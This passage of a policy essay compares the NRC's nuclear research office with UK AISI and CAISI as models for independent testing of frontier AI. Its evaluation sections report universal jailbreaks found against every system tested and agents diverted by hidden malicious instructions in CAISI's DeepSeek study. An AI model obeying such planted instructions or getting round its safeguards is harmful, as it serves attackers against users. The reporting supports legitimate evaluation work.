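Several US proposals, listed by Kalkar and colleagues, would give much of the testing to independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn official designation but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July, requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

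Private organisations can usually hire faster and pay more than governments, and competition might improve their methods. But Stein and colleagues note that auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again. Third-party evaluators also need developers' permission to conduct risk assessments, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors.

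They also argue that a verification organisation can't credibly certify its own methods, so someone else has to establish whether those methods are valid. In the biological example, that means research on whether a test predicts harm. Private verifiers could therefore take over much of an institute's routine testing, but public research on test methods would then become more useful because many audits would depend on it.

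### A federally funded laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, a type of laboratory that an outside organisation runs for a government agency. Its main argument against doing all the work inside government is pay. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. A small version of the laboratory would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full version to an existing centre with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up.

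This proposal resembles the NRC's arrangement, since Argonne, which did the cladding tests, is a centre of this type. The NRC's research office contributes people who can choose the questions, manage the work and judge the answers. The Department of Commerce would need such people too, because federal rules require a sponsor to have enough expertise to evaluate its centre. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an expanded CAISI could provide this oversight.

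The NRC's history gives reason to worry about the laboratory's mission. The laboratory would identify security risks in AI models and also help promote American AI exports. Congress broke up the AEC partly because it had a similar combination of duties.

### Does the NRC's research stifle its industry?

The NRC's critics, who ProPublica reports are found especially in Silicon Valley, blame it for holding back nuclear power. Some AI companies have a stake in the matter because they are investing directly in nuclear providers to power their data centres, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the British system, which it says punishes failure, cannot reward success and puts process before outcomes. If the research office contributes to such problems, an AI safety institute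 should be wary of copying it.

Most of this criticism concerns licensing and procedure, and the research office doesn't issue licences. But the dispute extends to the science behind the rules. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* reports that executive orders in 2025 required shorter licensing timelines and directed the NRC to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation exposure limits.

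Research can also create work for companies directly, as the sump studies did and the cladding findings may yet do. But the LOFT results gave the industry grounds to ask for relief. These cases don't show whether research has added more burdens than it has removed.

An AI safety institute that can't block a release would cause little delay through research alone. But if a law made developers wait for its results, slow research would hold up their products.

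## How independent the nuclear research office and today's AI institutes are

A government testing body can be free of the industry it checks and still depend on another part of government for its budget, or on a company for permission to test. Six questions separate these kinds of dependence. In early December 2026, the answers are roughly these:

| Question | NRC research office | UK AISI | CAISI |
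| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the research questions? | The commissioners and the licensing offices | Mostly the institute, within a remit set by ministers | The institute, the Department of Commerce and the White House |
| Who runs the tests? | NRC staff, national laboratories and contractors | Mostly its own staff | Mostly its own staff |
| Who pays? | Mostly licensees, through compulsory fees | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
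| What access is guaranteed? | Applicants must supply evidence to get a licence | None by law | None by law, but a voluntary federal framework covers access before release |
| Who may publish? | The NRC, apart from companies' confidential data | The institute | The institute |
| Who must act on the result? | The licensing offices, which can refuse approval | Nobody | Nobody, though the Department of Commerce has other powers |

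### Choosing the questions

West and colleagues explain that the research office can't start a project without the consent of the commissioners or of the offices that license and inspect plants. Those offices make requests at three levels, depending on a project's scope and cost. For work that doesn't fit these levels, such as long-term research, they and the research office agree on a research plan. After a project ends, the research office surveys the people who requested it about its quality and timeliness.

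This keeps the research useful for decisions, but it also gives the people who would have to deal with an unwelcome result a say in whether anyone looks for it. Section 205 offers little protection against this because it leaves the commissioners broad latitude over research priorities, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) points out. The office is much more independent of the industry than of the rest of the NRC.

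UK AISI has had more freedom to set its own agenda. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute chooses models that it expects to match or surpass the most capable ones available. It gives priority to risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially where government has special expertise and other testers aren't already doing the work. That led it to study chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, AI systems that act on their own, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. But the institute is part of a government department, and ministers narrowed its focus to security risks when they renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, after the paper was written.

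CAISI gets more direct instructions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and CAISI published its study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek two months later.

### Running the tests

The NRC hires Department of Energy laboratories for much of its experimental work, so it still depends on the department that promotes nuclear power. This is usually tolerable because the department is not the applicant when the NRC checks a power company's claim.

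Under a 1982 law, the Department of Energy had to develop an underground repository for nuclear waste, and the NRC had to decide whether to license it. Laboratories that the NRC would normally have hired were already helping the department with the project. They were independent enough for reactor research but too close to the department for this job, so in 1987 the NRC set up a separate research centre, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, at the non-profit Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio, Texas. When the department applied in 2008 to build the repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the centre's scientists helped the NRC review the application.

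The NRC also has a written agreement with the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research organisation. According to West and colleagues, the two share data and sometimes costs, but the NRC interprets the data itself, as in its other joint experiments.

UK AISI writes many of its own tests and runs them with Inspect, evaluation software that it built and made public. In the AI Security Institute's account, testing has three tiers:

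- **Light:** automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting
- **Standard:** one to two weeks of work tailored to the model, including new attacks on its safeguards and some testing by outside specialists
- **Elevated:** several weeks of intensive expert testing, sometimes with experiments that compare people who use the model with people who don't

A worrying result at one tier of testing triggers the next. This saves time, but experts might never test a dangerous model that scores low on the automated tests. The institute's staff call it an open scientific question how well automated tests can stand in for expert testing. They also say they have "a long way to go" before they can claim to find the most a model can do.

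UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Testers found one for every system they tested. They needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. That is a large improvement, and a developer could use the comparison to judge whether its own safeguards are keeping up. The comparison doesn't show how long a less skilled attacker would need.

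CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and tried to divert them with hidden malicious instructions. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents using the leading American models. In another test, which used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

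Those are big differences, and CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to measure them because anyone can download the models. But the study is not a close match for confirmatory research, because it compared foreign products with domestic ones on behalf of a department whose job includes promoting American business. A better test of CAISI's independence would be an equally blunt public report on an American model about to be released.

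### Paying for the work

The nuclear industry funds most of the NRC's budget. In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, published in April 2026, the agency asked for $892 million and expected to recover $756 million of it in fees.

The NRC's funding differs from that of an auditor paid by the company it audits because the fees are compulsory and a licensee can't switch to a more lenient regulator. The NRC charges companies for reviews of their own applications, but it generally funds research through annual fees spread across licensees, which are about $5.2 million for each operating reactor. A company therefore doesn't get a separate bill when researchers decide to check its claim. Taxpayers fund some other work, including developing rules and tools for advanced reactors.

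The industry can still press Congress to keep fees down, and Congress has capped the annual fee for power reactors at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. The estimated fee for 2027 is about $1.5 million below the cap, so the cap doesn't currently limit research.

Research across all of the NRC's programmes has a budget of about $66 million and 163 full-time posts in fiscal year 2026, which is roughly 7 percent of the agency's budget. (These totals come from adding up the research lines in the budget. They aren't an exact headcount for the research office, which also does other work.)

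Taxpayers fund the two AI institutes, so neither depends on developers for money. In 2025 UK AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is comparable to the NRC's research budget, though its field is much younger. CAISI began with far less, as Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024. That wouldn't pay for the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues recommend for a large jurisdiction.

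A body funded this way depends on the government's continued interest. The Department of Commerce created CAISI's predecessor without a law like section 205, and it didn't need one to change the institute's name and mission in June 2025. UK AISI has no founding statute either.

### Getting access before release

The NRC's strongest means of getting evidence from a company is its power to refuse a licence if the company withholds it. Section 205 also gives the NRC access to other federal agencies' facilities.

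The AI institutes have relied on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the US institute access to major models before and after release, and UK AISI has also tested models before release by arrangement with companies. Developers benefit too, since they get free testing by people with access to classified knowledge about threats. But a developer can decline, offer a limited version of the model, or leave very little time for testing.

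In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Thirty days would be enough for all but the longest of UK AISI's tests, if the developer handed over the finished model on the first day.

Later events were less voluntary than the order suggests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

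A developer may now find it risky to refuse access, which gives government testers more leverage than a voluntary agreement does. But the NRC's applicants know in advance what rules apply and what evidence they must supply. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that in early November the administration was still withholding details of the framework. Without them, outsiders can't tell which tests the government runs or how much weight CAISI's findings carry.

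### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have obtained access that government institutes may lack. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

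OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company admitted four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows why both the access and the redactions matter. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is close to what the NRC means by confirmatory research, because an outside team used a company's own data to check its safety claim.

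Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check the evidence themselves.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their day-to-day access better than their legal position, because METR works at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank can't send its examiners away.

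The NRC has to protect companies' confidential data too, and its public budget lists many prospective reactor projects only as "unnamed". But it publishes its research in its own technical reports and invites public comments on significant ones before they are final. Argonne's cladding data became public long before the NRC was ready to act on them. The AI evaluators' contracts, by contrast, give the company under examination a say in what is published. UK AISI and CAISI publish under their own names, but they need developers' goodwill for their next tests, which gives them some reason to be tactful.

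### Acting on the results

None of the three bodies can order a company to do anything. The research office gives its findings to the NRC's licensing offices and commissioners, who can take many years to act, as they have with the cladding findings. But they have the legal authority to refuse a licence or restrict a plant's operation, and they have to answer for their decisions.

UK AISI has no such partner. It passes its findings to developers, who decide what to fix, and to the government, which can prepare for the risk. It does not claim to certify models, and it considers the science too immature to give confident assurances that a system is safe. This position is sensible for a testing body, but it would complicate any law that made release depend on passing the institute's tests.

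The June withdrawal showed that the US Department of Commerce can stop a release with its existing export control powers. But export controls are an awkward substitute for a licensing office. Congress wrote them to restrict what leaves the country, so they don't set a safety standard that a developer's evidence could meet.

### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed at the NRC

The NRC is also changing quickly. According to Power Magazine, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed it to reorganise, revise its regulations and meet fixed licensing deadlines. The NRC now aligns its licensing schedules with 12- and 18-month review periods.

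The reformers mainly want the NRC to make decisions faster. The government wants more nuclear power, and the NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors. When the agency announced its reorganisation in February 2026, chairman Ho Nieh promised "more efficient and timely decision making", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026). A slow regulator can harm the public as well as companies, for example if a safer design isn't built while older plants keep running.

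By September the NRC had completed the reorganisation. It kept the research office, which federal law requires, but now classes it as a support office. The NRC also moved its technical training programmes there. The office had three technical divisions in 2014, and its current web page lists two, plus a training division.

Section 205 protects the office's existence but not its size. For fiscal year 2027, the NRC asked Congress for about $55 million for research, 17 percent less than in 2026, while the agency's total budget would fall by 8 percent. Research posts, which numbered 191 in the 2025 budget, would drop from 163 to 141.

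In its budget request for new reactors, the NRC would cut research by $4.4 million and increase licensing by $3.3 million. It attributes the research cut to the commissioners' direction to reduce the scope of research and to the need to move resources into licensing. The cut would reduce work including computer models, cyber security and studies of very small reactors. There is a case for this, since the NRC did some of that research to prepare for applications that are now arriving. But the NRC has the least experience with new designs and the greatest need of its own models for them. Congress may decide on different figures.

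The agency has also lost many staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that 510 employees, including many subject matter experts, had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, in *Nuclear Power* (28 September 2026).

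In 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly and pay them more. By July 2026 the agency had used neither, though it had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 staff. NRC officials told GAO that they first needed to finish the reorganisation and work out which skills the agency lacked. These figures cover the whole NRC, so they don't show how many researchers left.

The research office's outside reviewers also face cuts. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts established by law, advises the commissioners on reactor hazards and has usually reviewed the office's major results. According to PRIA's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, a summary of an official notice, the committee is reducing its work under the executive order to the minimum the law requires and will do more only if the commissioners direct it to.

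On 12 November the NRC announced a rule that would focus the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Nieh argues in the NRC release, reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), that this puts the committee's expertise where it matters most. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless the NRC receives significant objections.

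A committee that spends less time on familiar designs could have more time for difficult ones. But the commissioners, who control the research budget, may now also determine whether the committee examines a piece of research. If they did not want to pursue a question, they could choose not to fund the work and not to request a review of it.

Critics see a wider loss of independence. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, argue that political pressure on nuclear regulators will skew how they weigh costs and benefits and expose the public to more risk. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that handle the NRC's budget, were more measured in a letter of 18 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They supported an efficient regulator but doubted that the NRC had assessed the combined effect of changing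 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents.

They gave Nieh 15 days to supply the evidence behind the changes, the Advisory Committee's letters about them, and any formal objections from NRC staff. Those objections could be especially informative, because the agency's engineers and scientists would be among the first to notice if it could no longer check a company's claims.
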